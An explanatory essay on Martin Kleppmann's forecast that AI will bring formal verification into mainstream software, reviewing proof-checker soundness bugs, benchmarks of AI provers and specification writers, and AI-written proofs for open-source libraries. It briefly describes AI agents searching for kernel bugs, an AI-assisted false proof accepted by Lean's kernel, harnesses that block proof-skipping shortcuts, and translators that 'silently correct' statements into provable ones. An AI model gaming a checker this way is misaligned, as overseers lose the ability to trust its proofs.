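# Martin Kleppmann's case for AI-driven formal verification, compared with AI theorem provers and proposals for provably safe AI

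## Kleppmann's argument and what it predicts

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input the statement covers. Researchers have practised it for decades, but mostly on small programs where a mistake would be very serious, because the proofs take so much expert labour. In *Prediction*, a short blog post of 8 December 2025, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argued that AI will soon do that labour and that formal verification will then move into mainstream software engineering.

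Kleppmann is an associate professor at the University of Cambridge, where he works on security protocols and on "local-first" software, which makes users less dependent on cloud services. Programmers mostly know him for *Designing Data-Intensive Applications*, a handbook on databases and distributed systems now in its second edition (Kleppmann and Riccomini, 2026).

### Tests, proofs and specifications

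To prove that a function sorts lists of numbers correctly, someone must first write a specification, which is a precise, formal statement of the property to prove. For sorting, it has two parts. For any input list *xs*, the output list *ys* must be in order (*ys*[*i*] ≤ *ys*[*j*] whenever *i* < *j*), and every value must occur exactly as often in *ys* as in *xs*. The second part is easy to forget, but without it, a function that always returns the empty list would meet the specification.

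Suppose a programmer writes a sorting function that accidentally drops repeated values. It passes tests on [3, 1, 2], [5, 4] and the empty list. It fails on [2, 2, 1], but the programmer won't find out without testing a list with repeats. More tests help, but nobody will try all of the roughly 10^96 different lists of ten 32-bit integers. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests*, an essay from Stanford, makes the same point about AI-written code, which can pass every test in a suite and still fail on an input the suite leaves out.

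A proof covers every list. For insertion sort, which builds a sorted list by inserting one number at a time, the usual proof is by induction on the length of the list. The empty list is already sorted. The next step is to assume that the function sorts every list of length *n* and show that inserting one more number keeps the list in order and adds exactly one occurrence of that number. The function then sorts every list of length *n* + 1, and therefore lists of any length. The proof fails for the faulty version because inserting a 2 into a list that already contains a 2 doesn't add another.

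A proof guarantees only what the specification states. Neither of the two conditions limits running time, so a very slow sorting function could still be proved correct.

Programmers write such proofs with two main kinds of tool. One is the proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle. Spiwack (2026), in *Are we formal proofs yet?*, describes the idea as writing theorems and proofs in a language a computer can read, so that a program can check them. A person or an AI supplies the steps ("use induction on this list, then simplify"), and a small core called the kernel, or proof checker, accepts or rejects the finished proof. The result doesn't depend on how anyone came up with the steps.

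The alternative is a verification-aware language such as Dafny, or a tool such as Verus for the language Rust. The programmer annotates fairly ordinary code with what each function requires of its inputs, what it guarantees about its outputs, and what stays true on every pass through a loop. The tool turns the annotations into logical formulas, and an automatic solver looks for the proof. If the solver succeeds, nobody has to write proof steps, but if it fails, the programmer has to work out whether the code is wrong or the solver only needs a hint. The solver is a large program, and usually no small kernel rechecks its results.

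Kleppmann names Rocq, Isabelle, Lean, F* and Agda. The programmer Simon Willison briefly endorsed the argument the next day in *Prediction* (2025), presenting it as a case for Dafny, Nagini and Verus, which rely on solvers. Most of the argument applies equally well to both kinds of tool, but Kleppmann's point about the small proof checker fits proof assistants much better than solvers.

### Why verification stayed rare

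Kleppmann's main example of how much work formal verification used to take is seL4, a microkernel (the small central part of an operating system, which controls access to the hardware). As of 2009 it consisted of 8,700 lines of C. Proving it correct took 200,000 lines of Isabelle and 20 person-years. That is about 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of work for each line of code, assuming roughly 220 working days a year. Kleppmann makes what he calls a wild guess that a few hundred people in the world know how to write such proofs. Even engineers who build medical devices and aircraft rarely use formal methods.

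The post puts the economics in a sentence: for most systems, the bugs are expected to cost less than the proofs that would eliminate them. With the cost of the specification added, verification pays when

*S* + *P* < *B*

where *S* is the cost of writing the specification, *P* is the cost of the proof, and *B* is the expected cost of the bugs that the proof would remove (the probability of each possible bug times the damage it would do, summed over all of them).

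As a hypothetical example, suppose a component has 1,000 lines and its bugs would cost $50,000. At seL4's rate, the proof would take about 500 person-days, or $500,000 at $1,000 a day, so verification wouldn't be worthwhile. If AI cut the cost of the proof to $5,000 and an expert spent ten days on the specification, for $10,000, the total would be $15,000 and verification would be well worth it. But if the bugs would cost only $5,000, verification would lose money even with a free proof, because the specification would still cost $10,000. Cheaper proofs therefore make many more programs worth verifying, and the cost of specifications then becomes the main limit.

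Kleppmann also points out that users rather than developers bear much of the cost of bugs. If the developer bears only a fraction *f* of that cost, verification is worthwhile for the developer only when *S* + *P* < *fB*, which is a harder condition to meet. AI lowers *P* but does not change *f*, so some software worth verifying for society as a whole will still go unverified.

### Three premises and two concessions

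The first premise is that *P* is about to fall sharply. When Kleppmann wrote the post, coding assistants could already produce proof scripts in several languages, but a human specialist had to guide them. He extrapolates from there to full automation within a few years, with little argument beyond the trend. In a message to subscribers about the post, *AI will make formal verification go mainstream*, he says more mildly that fully automatic proof "seems within reach".

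The second premise concerns demand. If a person has to carefully review all the code an AI writes, the team hasn't saved much time, according to the message. A proof could take the place of the review. A team that verifies its code would then also save the cost of human review, *R*, so the inequality becomes *S* + *P* < *fB* + *R*. Saving *R* could matter more than avoiding bugs, because a team that reviews its code incurs *R* on every change, including changes that turn out to be fine. But reviewers also notice problems other than violations of a specification, such as a function that is slow, logs a password, or solves the wrong problem. A team saves all of *R* only if its specification covers everything the reviewer would have caught.

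The third premise is that a strict checker makes up for an unreliable generator. Language models produce plausible nonsense, which is a serious problem when they answer a legal or medical question and nothing catches the mistake. In a proof assistant, the checker rejects the nonsense and the model tries again, so failed attempts only waste computing time. This is why Kleppmann considers proof writing one of the best uses for language models.

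From these premises, Kleppmann concludes that a person would state the desired properties, and AI would produce the code along with a proof that it has them. Nobody would read the code, just as programmers today don't read the machine code that a compiler produces. This comparison somewhat overstates the similarity, because a compiler starts from a complete program, whereas a specification like the one for sorting leaves many choices to the AI.

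Kleppmann concedes that verified software won't be free of bugs, because the difficulty moves to knowing whether the specification states the properties people cared about. He replies that writing a specification is far quicker than writing a proof by hand. AI could also help by translating between formal and natural language, and he calls the chance of losing subtleties in translation "a manageable risk". He gives no evidence for that judgement, and controlled tests have since measured how often AI-written specifications are wrong. Practitioners agree with him about the shift. In September, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) wrote in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck had moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. They work for a verification company that sells this expertise, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but it also follows from the inequality once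 *P* is small.

Kleppmann also concedes that culture, rather than technology, will probably soon be the limit, because engineers will be slow to realise that formal methods have become practical.

### Can a false proof get past the checker?

The third premise depends on Kleppmann's claim that the proof checker is a small amount of code that is itself verified, which makes it "virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past the checker". Events in 2026 gave some reason to doubt this claim.

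A soundness bug is an error that lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. A single one undermines every proof the checker accepts, because any statement follows from a contradiction. In early 2026 Tristan Stérin set AI agents to search for such bugs in Rocq and Lean. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it, as did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker for Lean written in a different programming language.

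The disproof was wrong. According to the Lean developers' postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the kernel skipped a check when handling one unusual kind of data definition. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan cut the disproof down to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and the developers pushed a fix an hour later. Lean's notes for version 4.32.2 (2026) are also dated 28 July.

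Lean's release notes for version 4.33.0, from August 2026, list fixes for five definite soundness bugs, including the July one, and one possible bug. Two of the five also affected people who check finished proofs with comparator, a separate tool meant for proofs from untrusted sources. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post about the affair on Machine Logic, the blog of Isabelle's creator Lawrence Paulson, notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants too.

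Kleppmann's phrase "itself verified" is too strong for Lean's official kernel, which nobody has proved correct. His more important claim, that bad proofs almost never get through, holds up better. Nobody writing proofs in the normal way could have exploited the July bug, because Lean's front end catches the faulty definition. Exploiting it required a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel. Fooling nanoda as well required a second, unrelated bug, which nanoda's developers had fixed a week before the report. A team running current versions of both checkers would have been safe from this particular proof.

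"It doesn't matter if they hallucinate" is a good argument about random mistakes, which have almost no chance of hitting an obscure hole in a kernel, but a weaker one about a capable AI agent that keeps trying things until the checker accepts one. Kumar thinks it a coincidence that the disproof used such a recently reported nanoda bug, but can't rule out that the model had seen the report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that the timing reflects the arrival of models strong enough to find such bugs. Independent checkers also help less when they share parts of their design. A third checker, lean4lean, had the July bug too, because its developers had carried over that part of the official design. The premise still holds for teams that use several truly independent checkers, keep them up to date, and restrict what AI-written proof code can do. It was always weaker for Dafny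 and similar tools, where people trust a large solver.

### The first replies

On 16 December 2025, evakhoury (2025) posted a link to the essay on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, under the title *AI will make formal verification go mainstream*. The thread drew 434 comments. One commenter, QuadrupleA, listed everyday problems that proofs don't address: confusing user interfaces, outside services that change, customers who aren't sure what they want, and the complex interactions between browsers, networks and databases. QuadrupleA agreed, however, that proofs suit a compression codec or a parser.

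The deeper form of this objection is that most software has no clear specification. Often the code is the only full description of what a program is supposed to do, and teams find out what they want by building something and watching people use it. In that situation *S* includes working out what the program should do as well as writing it down, so making proofs easier to produce doesn't help. This seems right for a lot of business software, but it leaves out properties that nearly every program should have, such as never crashing on malformed input or never reading outside its own memory. Those are easy to state, and security depends on them. Type systems, which compilers use to rule out whole classes of errors, are a modest form of verification that became mainstream by checking general, easily stated properties like these.

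A related worry is who will check the specifications. If only a few hundred people can write formal proofs, not many more can read a formal specification closely enough to find its flaws. An AI can write both the specification and the proof, but the person who asked for them may be unable to tell whether the specification matches what they intended. A human expert also has to step in when an agent gets stuck, and must then work on code that no human wrote.

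Alperen Keles, a researcher in software testing, agreed with Kleppmann's forecast in December 2025 but gave his own post the title "Test, don't (just) verify". There are good reasons for the "just":

- A failed search for a proof is weak evidence. The theorem may be false, or the prover may have missed the proof. A random test that turns up a counterexample settles the matter at once.
- A proof needs a mathematical model of whatever it is about, and for some things, like running speed on a modern processor, good models hardly exist. Measuring the speed is easy.
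- Code that is easy to reason about is often slow. One remedy is to verify a simple version, write a fast version for actual use, and run both on huge numbers of random inputs to see whether they ever disagree.

The record of CompCert, a verified C compiler, supports using both proofs and tests. Random testing that exposed hundreds of bugs in the compilers GCC and Clang found none in CompCert's verified compilation passes, but found two in an unverified part.

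In a 2026 interview, Kleppmann repeated his premises that AI makes proofs easier to produce and that human review is a bottleneck, but he was more specific about where proofs are worth having. He named security, where one small bug can compromise a whole system, and algorithms that would corrupt data if they were wrong. He called tests a very good starting point and advised beginners to try model checkers, which explore the possible behaviours of a design, before proof assistants. This position is narrower and easier to defend than the future the post describes, in which programmers no longer look at their code.

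### Five predictions

The argument contains several predictions, and some could come true without the others.

1. The cost of verification falls steeply from seL4's half a person-day per line. A fair measure has to include the hours spent on specifications and on models of the surrounding system, as well as the AI's computing bill.
2. AI writes the proofs without a specialist guiding it. What counts here is real code with all its awkward features, since textbook exercises are much easier.
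3. Teams stop reviewing code that comes with a proof. This is a prediction about behaviour, and it goes badly if serious bugs keep turning up in verified programs, outside what the specifications cover.
4. The risk in specifications stays manageable. That depends on how often an AI-written specification departs from what its author meant, and on how often somebody notices.
5. Formal verification goes mainstream "in the foreseeable future". The post sets no date and no threshold, so people can disagree about whether it has already happened. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wrote in November that it has, and pointed to the growing number of startups, to the interest among people who lead the major AI coding tools, and to the project in which Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports security proofs for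 123 open-source libraries. That shows a lot of activity among AI companies and verification specialists. Better evidence for Kleppmann's version would be ordinary software teams that require proofs before they release their code.

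## How well AI writes proofs and specifications in controlled tests

Kleppmann's forecast depends on AI being able both to write the right statements and to prove them. By 2026, AI systems could prove most of the statements in standard tests when somebody else supplied them. They were worse at writing the right statements themselves, although the newest models seem to make far fewer mistakes.

### Proving mathematical theorems

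In a mathematical test, the AI receives a theorem already stated in a language such as Lean and only has to prove it. In most current systems, a language model proposes a proof, and a proof checker either accepts it or returns an error message, often with the goals that remain unproved. After an error, the model revises the proof or tries another approach. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* describes a simple agent that adds to this loop a search through known theorems and some control over what stays in the model's context. At the same cost, refining one proof this way worked better than generating many independent attempts. The software around the model also has to block cheating. The system in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), for example, bans the commands that let an author leave out part of a proof.

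Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses reinforcement learning. It attempts a huge number of Lean problems and learns to choose better steps from the proofs that the checker accepts. In 2024 AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, splits a theorem into smaller claims called subgoals. For instance, to prove that 6 divides *n*³ − *n* for every whole number *n*, it could prove separately that 2 and 3 divide it, then combine the results. Its developers reported that it solved 88.9% of MiniF2F, a set of mostly school-level competition problems. It solved only 49 of the 658 problems on PutnamBench, which are drawn from a much harder American undergraduate competition.

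Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, has a component that proposes intermediate results (lemmas) in ordinary mathematical language and translates them into Lean, where a search procedure looks for proofs. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) cites Aristotle's gold-medal-level performance on the 2025 olympiad problems.

PutnamBench went from very hard to nearly solved in about a year. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) notes that Seed-Prover passed 50% in August 2025. In May 2026, Klaus and colleagues cited a score of 99.4% for Aleph, Logical Intelligence's prover.

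In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, this took 11 days and about six billion output tokens. The agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Early attempts went badly because the agents lost track of the project. They succeeded on a platform that records which theorems depend on which, so each agent could see what to prove next. A researcher gave only occasional instructions about priorities.

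The agents followed a published human proof, so they didn't have to discover the argument. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the mathematician with a five-year grant for the same job thinks we can learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what formalisation can now do. The proof is untidy, and Anthropic acknowledges that Mathlib wouldn't accept it as it stands.

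People can trust the result without reading all 13 million lines, because Lean checked the proof and a separate tool confirmed that the final statement matches the one in Mathlib. Misstating one of the 29,500 intermediate theorems could have wasted Claude's effort, but it couldn't make the final theorem false. Only the final statement has to express the intended meaning. It is one line about whole numbers, while specifications of real programs are seldom so short or familiar.

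### Proving programs correct

Tests on programs differ in how much they give the AI. DafnyBench, the usual starting point for Dafny, gives it 782 programs with their specifications and asks only for the missing annotations, a task that *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) classes as local repair. Bursuc and colleagues, who include the physicist Max Tegmark, supplied a formal specification and asked for both code and proof, a task they call "vericoding". *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) supplies code and specifications from real Rust systems and asks only for proofs. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) uses a Lean test called CLEVER, in which the AI starts from an English description and writes everything else.

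| Test | Language | AI receives | AI writes | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, as reported by Bursuc and colleagues | Dafny | Specification and code | Annotations | 96% in 2025, up from 68% a year earlier |
| Vericoding, Bursuc and colleagues | Dafny | Specification | Code and proof | 82% in 2025 |
| Vericoding, Bursuc and colleagues | Verus | Specification | Code and proof | 44% in 2025 |
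| Vericoding, Bursuc and colleagues | Lean | Specification | Code and proof | 27% in 2025 |
| VeruSAGE-Bench, Yang and colleagues | Verus | Specification, code and statements of helper lemmas | Proof | 94%, with a model from late 2025 |
| CLEVER, Sosso and colleagues | Lean | English description | Specification, code and proof | 96% of feasible tasks in 2026, on a lenient measure |

The 96% on DafnyBench counts a program as solved if any of the tested models solved it. The best single model reached about 89%.

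The vericoding scores for the three languages aren't directly comparable, because most of the Lean tasks came from a collection that had no Dafny or Verus version. Some of those tasks also required several functions that work together. On most tasks, models had only five attempts, but they could change the code to make the proof easier, which a team verifying existing software often can't do. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) also repair code and proof together in response to the verifier's messages.

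VeruSAGE-Bench is a better test of Kleppmann's first premise, that AI will soon do the expert's proof work. Its 849 tasks come from eight projects, including operating systems, storage systems and a memory allocator. The tasks average 498 lines of specification, compared with 8 to 25 in earlier Verus tests. Claude Opus 4.5 proved 94% of them. It did about equally well on an operating system that wasn't public before its training ended, so memorisation doesn't explain the score. Revising failed proofs matters a great deal here. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proved 81% of the tasks, but only 3% on its first attempt.

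In 460 of these tasks, the AI still had some human help, because the original developers had broken the proof into lemmas and the AI could see what those lemmas said. When Yang and colleagues removed the lemmas, Opus 4.5's success rate on the same tasks fell from 92% to 87%, and the average cost reached $52 per task. On the hardest project, the model proved only 41% of tasks, at $96 per task.

That project depends on inductive invariants, properties that stay true at every step of a program. Finding one often requires proving something stronger than the programmer wanted. Suppose *x* and *y* both start at 0, and each step adds *y* to *x* and then adds 1 to *y*. The claim "*x* is never negative" is true, but it can't be proved by induction on its own, because it allows *x* = 0 and *y* = −5, and the next step would then make *x* negative. The stronger claim "neither *x* nor *y* is ever negative"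 can be proved this way. In larger systems, a claim that is strong enough can be very hard to find. Klaus and colleagues also had to find loop invariants by hand when they verified cryptographic code in Rust, even though they were using Aleph and Aristotle.

### Starting from an English description

The CLEVER test comes closest to what Kleppmann describes. *CLEVER* (2025) reported that the best systems completed one of the test's 161 tasks. A year later, Sosso and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a valid specification, a program and a proof for 151 of the 157 tasks that can be completed. An earlier version of their study, *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, reported similarly high proof-writing scores on the correct parts of CLEVER and *VERINA* (2025), another Lean test.

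The AI agents themselves judged whether each specification was "valid", meaning a reasonable reading of the English, and the researchers inspected Claude's judgements. CLEVER's own rule is much stricter because it requires a formal proof that the AI's specification is equivalent to a reference specification written by a person. The best agent met this rule on only 59 of the 161 tasks.

Most of the difference comes from errors in the human references. Sosso and colleagues found that 80 of the 161 were arguably wrong, and the CLEVER team accepted all of these findings. Fifteen of them said "P and Q" where they should have said "if P, then Q". For example, a function might be meant to return the largest number in a list if the list isn't empty. If the specification says "the list isn't empty *and* the result is its largest number", no program can satisfy it, because the first half is false for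 an empty list whatever the program returns.

Attempts to prove the programs correct exposed only about half of the faulty reference specifications. For most of the others, the agents wrote a program and proved that it met the faulty specification. This makes the risk that Kleppmann called manageable harder to spot. But if human authors get half of the specifications wrong for small textbook-style functions, AI doesn't have to be flawless to do better.

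### Measuring faithfulness

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact definition of a faithful specification. Let *I* be the set of input-output pairs that the English description allows, and *F* the set that the formal specification allows. The specification is sound if *F* ⊆ *I* and complete if *I* ⊆ *F*. A faithful specification is both, so *F* = *I*.

Suppose a program must find the leftmost 20 in the sorted list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30]. Counting from zero, the correct position is 1. A specification that only requires the program to return the position of any 20 is unsound because it also allows 3, so a verifier could approve a program that gives the wrong answer. A specification that only covers lists without repeated values is incomplete because it excludes this list. This can also be dangerous, since a proof would not cover how the program handles repeated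 values.

Agarwal and colleagues gave six models 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, and asked for Verus specifications. They turned each specification into a program that could accept or reject concrete examples, then ran it on the contest's official tests and on "hacks", inputs that contestants devised to break each other's code. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed every test on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. The three open models did so on between 21.5% and 25.5%. Each model had $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem, so a larger budget might have raised the scores. However, a specification can pass all the tests and still be wrong.

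Many of the errors were the dangerous kind, in which a specification accepts something it should reject. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6% if the tests had only checked that its specifications accepted valid inputs and correct outputs, but these errors lowered its score by almost 19 points. The model still wrote correct Python for 153 of 187 problems where its specification was bad.

*VerusEval* (2026) reports a similar gap between getting a specification past the verifier and getting it right. It covers 13,716 AI-written outputs on 762 tasks. Only 42.3% of the outputs the verifier accepted passed three further checks without a warning. The checks look for trivial specifications, try known inputs and outputs, and test equivalence with another contract. Some warnings may be false alarms, but workflows and models with higher acceptance rates didn't consistently produce more correct specifications.

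### Translating mathematics, and the newest models

Autoformalization, the translation of informal statements into a formal language, raises the same problem in mathematics. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. Of the translations by an agent built on GPT-5.2, 87.2% compiled, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% of the total as faithful. The judges rejected 67 translations that compiled, and human reviewers confirmed that 54 of these were wrong. In a much smaller test in *TheoremGraph* (2026), a model without library search wrote 24 statements, of which 22 passed Lean's type checker but only five were correct.

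One of the agent's errors is easy to miss because its Lean statement looks almost the same as the textbook's. In the textbook, a nonempty set of matrices that is closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. This relies on an unstated assumption that the matrices are invertible, which the Lean version omits. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the conditions but doesn't contain the identity. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, argue that evaluators must account for such context and unstated conventions, which they do by labelling matching phrases in the informal and formal versions.

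The loop that works well for proofs has mixed effects here. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 statements that compiled, of which the judges accepted 45. When Zhang and colleagues gave it Lean's error messages, 203 statements compiled and the judges accepted 127. The model wrote many more faithful statements, but the number that compiled and that the judges rejected also rose, from 9 to 76. Lean's messages help the model write a statement that compiles, but that statement may no longer be the one the user wanted.

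Newer models do far better. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each produced translations that the judge, GPT-5.2, accepted for 83% of the statements, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2 itself. A further AI review found real errors in only 4 of the 54 translations that the judge rejected, so the true success rate may be well above 83%. These results call for caution because nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted, the models may have seen the textbooks in training, and Opus 5.5 took part in reviewing its own work. Still, results from models of early 2026 probably understate what current models can do.

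As models improve, an AI judge's warnings become less informative. Suppose a fraction *e* of the translations are wrong, the judge misses a fraction *m* of the wrong ones, and it rejects a fraction *f* of the good ones. Then the share of its rejections that are real errors is

*e*(1 − *m*) / [*e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)*f*]

Suppose a judge misses 10% of wrong translations and rejects 10% of correct ones. If 30% of the translations are wrong, 79% of its rejections are real errors. If only 1% are wrong, that falls to 8%, and anyone investigating the rejections will spend most of their time on false alarms. Judges also miss errors. When Agarwal and colleagues used GPT-5.3-Codex to judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that tests had shown to be wrong.

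### When the original statement is wrong

A faithful translation must preserve mistakes in the original so that people can find them. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 12,784 reasoning steps from correct mathematical solutions. The researchers used a language model to introduce an error into each step, then asked eight AI systems to translate both versions into Lean. If Lean could prove the translation of a wrong step, the system had "silently corrected" it.

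In one example, the original step is "if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 45", which is correct because 3^(*x*+2) = 3^*x* × 3² = 5 × 9. The altered step has 51 instead of 45, which is false when *x* is a real number (about 1.46). But Kimina, a specialised translation model, made *x* a natural number in the altered version. The powers of 3 are then 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, so 3^*x* is never 5. Because the condition never holds, the whole statement counts as true, and Lean accepts a proof of it, as it would with any other number in place of 51.

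The same thing can happen with a program. If its specification only covers inputs that can't exist, every program meets it, and the proof is worthless.

All four specialised translators often made silent corrections, and those that handled correct steps best made them most often. Cornish and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of training them to produce provable statements. General-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made silent corrections much less often. The test counts an error only when its prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, exposes it, so the real rates of unfaithful translation are probably higher.

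### Large projects and human reviewers

The costs in VeruSAGE-Bench support Kleppmann's forecast of much cheaper proofs, at least for individual functions. Human experts wrote about 54 lines of proof per task. At seL4's rate of roughly 45 lines per person-day, a proof of that length would take a little over a day and cost about $1,200 at $1,000 a day. Opus 4.5 averaged $13.65 per task. The comparison is very rough because a line of Isabelle and a line of Verus don't represent the same amount of work, and humans had already written the specifications and divided up the problem.

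The cost of a whole project is much less clear. Yang and colleagues put everything each proof needed into a single file, and they warn that costs can rise steeply when an agent has to work through a large codebase. A team may also have to pay again each time it edits a function. Running Opus 4.5 on one task cost more than $500, and it still failed. Yang and colleagues have no evidence that models can turn a whole project's goals into good specifications for each function while also fixing bugs in the code.

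A smaller experiment shows how much supervision such work can still need. Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026), in *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, had Claude write a specification and proof for a linked list in Rust. Verus eventually reported no errors, but the proof still relied on 11 assumptions that Verus accepted without proof, down from 75. The user also had to point out things Claude had left out.

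None of these experiments gave ordinary programmers an AI-written specification and measured how often they noticed a flaw. The indirect evidence isn't encouraging. Pairs of reviewers who checked translations for Zhang and colleagues agreed on only 76% to 91% of cases in one sample. In another sample, most of the reviewers approved two translations that Lean later showed to be wrong. The people who wrote and curated CLEVER's references also missed the faulty ones.

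One response is to write specifications in a form that programmers know. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses a "harness", a program that calls the code under test and signals an error if something goes wrong. The AI must prove that the harness never signals an error. Developers already write simpler harnesses for testing, so they might find these easier to check than pages of logic. However, the proofs are harder because they must cover arbitrarily long sequences of calls. Lim and colleagues have released their harnesses as open challenges for AI provers.

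## What AI has proved about real software, and on what assumptions

Many open-source libraries already have simple harnesses for fuzzing, a kind of testing in which a program feeds the harness huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and waits for a crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs such tests continuously. In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem turned some of these tests into theorems, and Claude proved the theorems for 239 entry points (the places where a test feeds data into a library) in 123 libraries. Google DeepMind followed in November with proofs about the encryption code of the messaging app Signal. Most of what is known about these projects comes from the firms that carried them out, directly or through the press.

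### From fuzz tests to theorems

A fuzz test checks one input at a time. The corresponding theorem is:

for every input *x* smaller than 64 MB, the program run on *x* exits normally.

The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) defines a normal exit as one without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion.

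A proof that a harness never crashes also proves that its assertions hold. For example, a harness might compress some data, decompress the result, and deliberately crash if the output differs from the original. Proving that this harness never crashes also proves that compression loses nothing. Fonseca, in *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, lists several properties of this kind that the project covered, including agreement with a reference implementation. But if a harness has no assertions about results, a parser that reports every document as empty could pass.

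Using existing tests also avoided most of the work of writing specifications, *S* in Kleppmann's inequality, because the maintainers had already written some of what they wanted their libraries to do as ordinary code. This largely explains how one project could cover 123 libraries. Reusing tests wouldn't help a team whose most important requirement isn't in any test.

For example, suppose a program copies *n* bytes into a 1,024-byte buffer. The prover has to show that *n* ≤ 1,024 whenever the copy runs. If an earlier check guarantees this, the proof can continue. Otherwise, the prover looks for an input that makes *n* too large, and may find a real bug.

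Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). They included logic errors and a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. According to Anthropic, some of the bugs had gone undetected for years. Fuzzing can miss bugs that only rare combinations of input trigger. If a crash requires one particular eight-byte value, a purely random guess has about one chance in 18 quintillion of hitting it. Real fuzzers improve on those odds by tracking which parts of the code each input reaches, but they can still miss it.

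### Why the proofs are about compiled code

Claude's theorems concern compiled programs for RISC-V, an open processor instruction set. A proof about C source code would need a mathematical model of C, and anyone relying on it would have to trust the compiler. A proof about the compiled program needs a model of the processor's instructions instead. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) gives the smaller trusted base as a reason to work on compiled code. The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it seems to mean. The same method works for programs from many compilers and languages, and nobody has to rewrite old code in a language designed for verification.

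The theorems are about libraries compiled for RISC-V, but most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model, and most phones use ARM. A library compiled for x86 or ARM is a different program, so the theorems don't cover it. A mistake in the C source will often affect every version, so the RISC-V proof is good evidence about the others. However, C leaves the effect of some operations undefined, and compilers may handle those differently on each processor. Leip's team has started on x86 directly, with a proof about one complete Linux program.

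The proofs also assume a simplified computer. Each program has a single thread and a fixed amount of memory, and loads no libraries while it runs. A mathematical model takes the place of Linux. A crash could still happen if two threads change the same data at once or if the hardware is faulty. An application might also call the library in a way the fuzz test never does.

Some libraries needed repairs before Claude could prove anything about them, so the guarantee doesn't cover anyone still running the old version. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no changes, along with specifications for targets that Claude couldn't prove. Outsiders can use those specifications to see where the method fails.

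### Longer proofs, less human labour

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) takes its title from the project's total size. The proofs are in Rocq, whose kernel checked them. For one entry point with 391 lines of C, Claude wrote 630,000 lines of proof, or about 1,600 lines per line of code, compared with about 23 for seL4.

Much of the increase comes from verifying compiled code. One line of C can become many machine instructions, and the compiled program also contains standard library code that the 391 lines leave out. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program with 18,000 instructions. That is about 33 lines of proof per instruction, much lower than the ratio per line of C.

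An AI also has less reason to keep a proof short. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, points out that once the statement is correct, in principle only the existence of a proof matters. In practice, though, a very complicated proof can make the checker run out of memory, and people have to repair proofs when the code changes. The seL4 team, which spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation, had good reason to organise its proofs for easy repair. Ease of repair matters less if an AI can write a new proof instead.

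Human labour fell even as the proofs grew. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes, and Anthropic's post lists 15 authors. If all of them had worked full-time for four weeks, the total would be 300 person-days, compared with 20 person-years for seL4. That is a little over one person-day per entry point. This is only a rough guess and leaves out earlier work on the tools.

Computing now makes up much more of the cost. AI companies charge by the token, a small piece of text, and a proof of 630,000 lines takes many tokens even before counting failed attempts. Fonseca thinks companies currently subsidise token prices, and that users may have to economise on proofs again when prices rise. Higher prices would most affect teams that reprove their code after every change.

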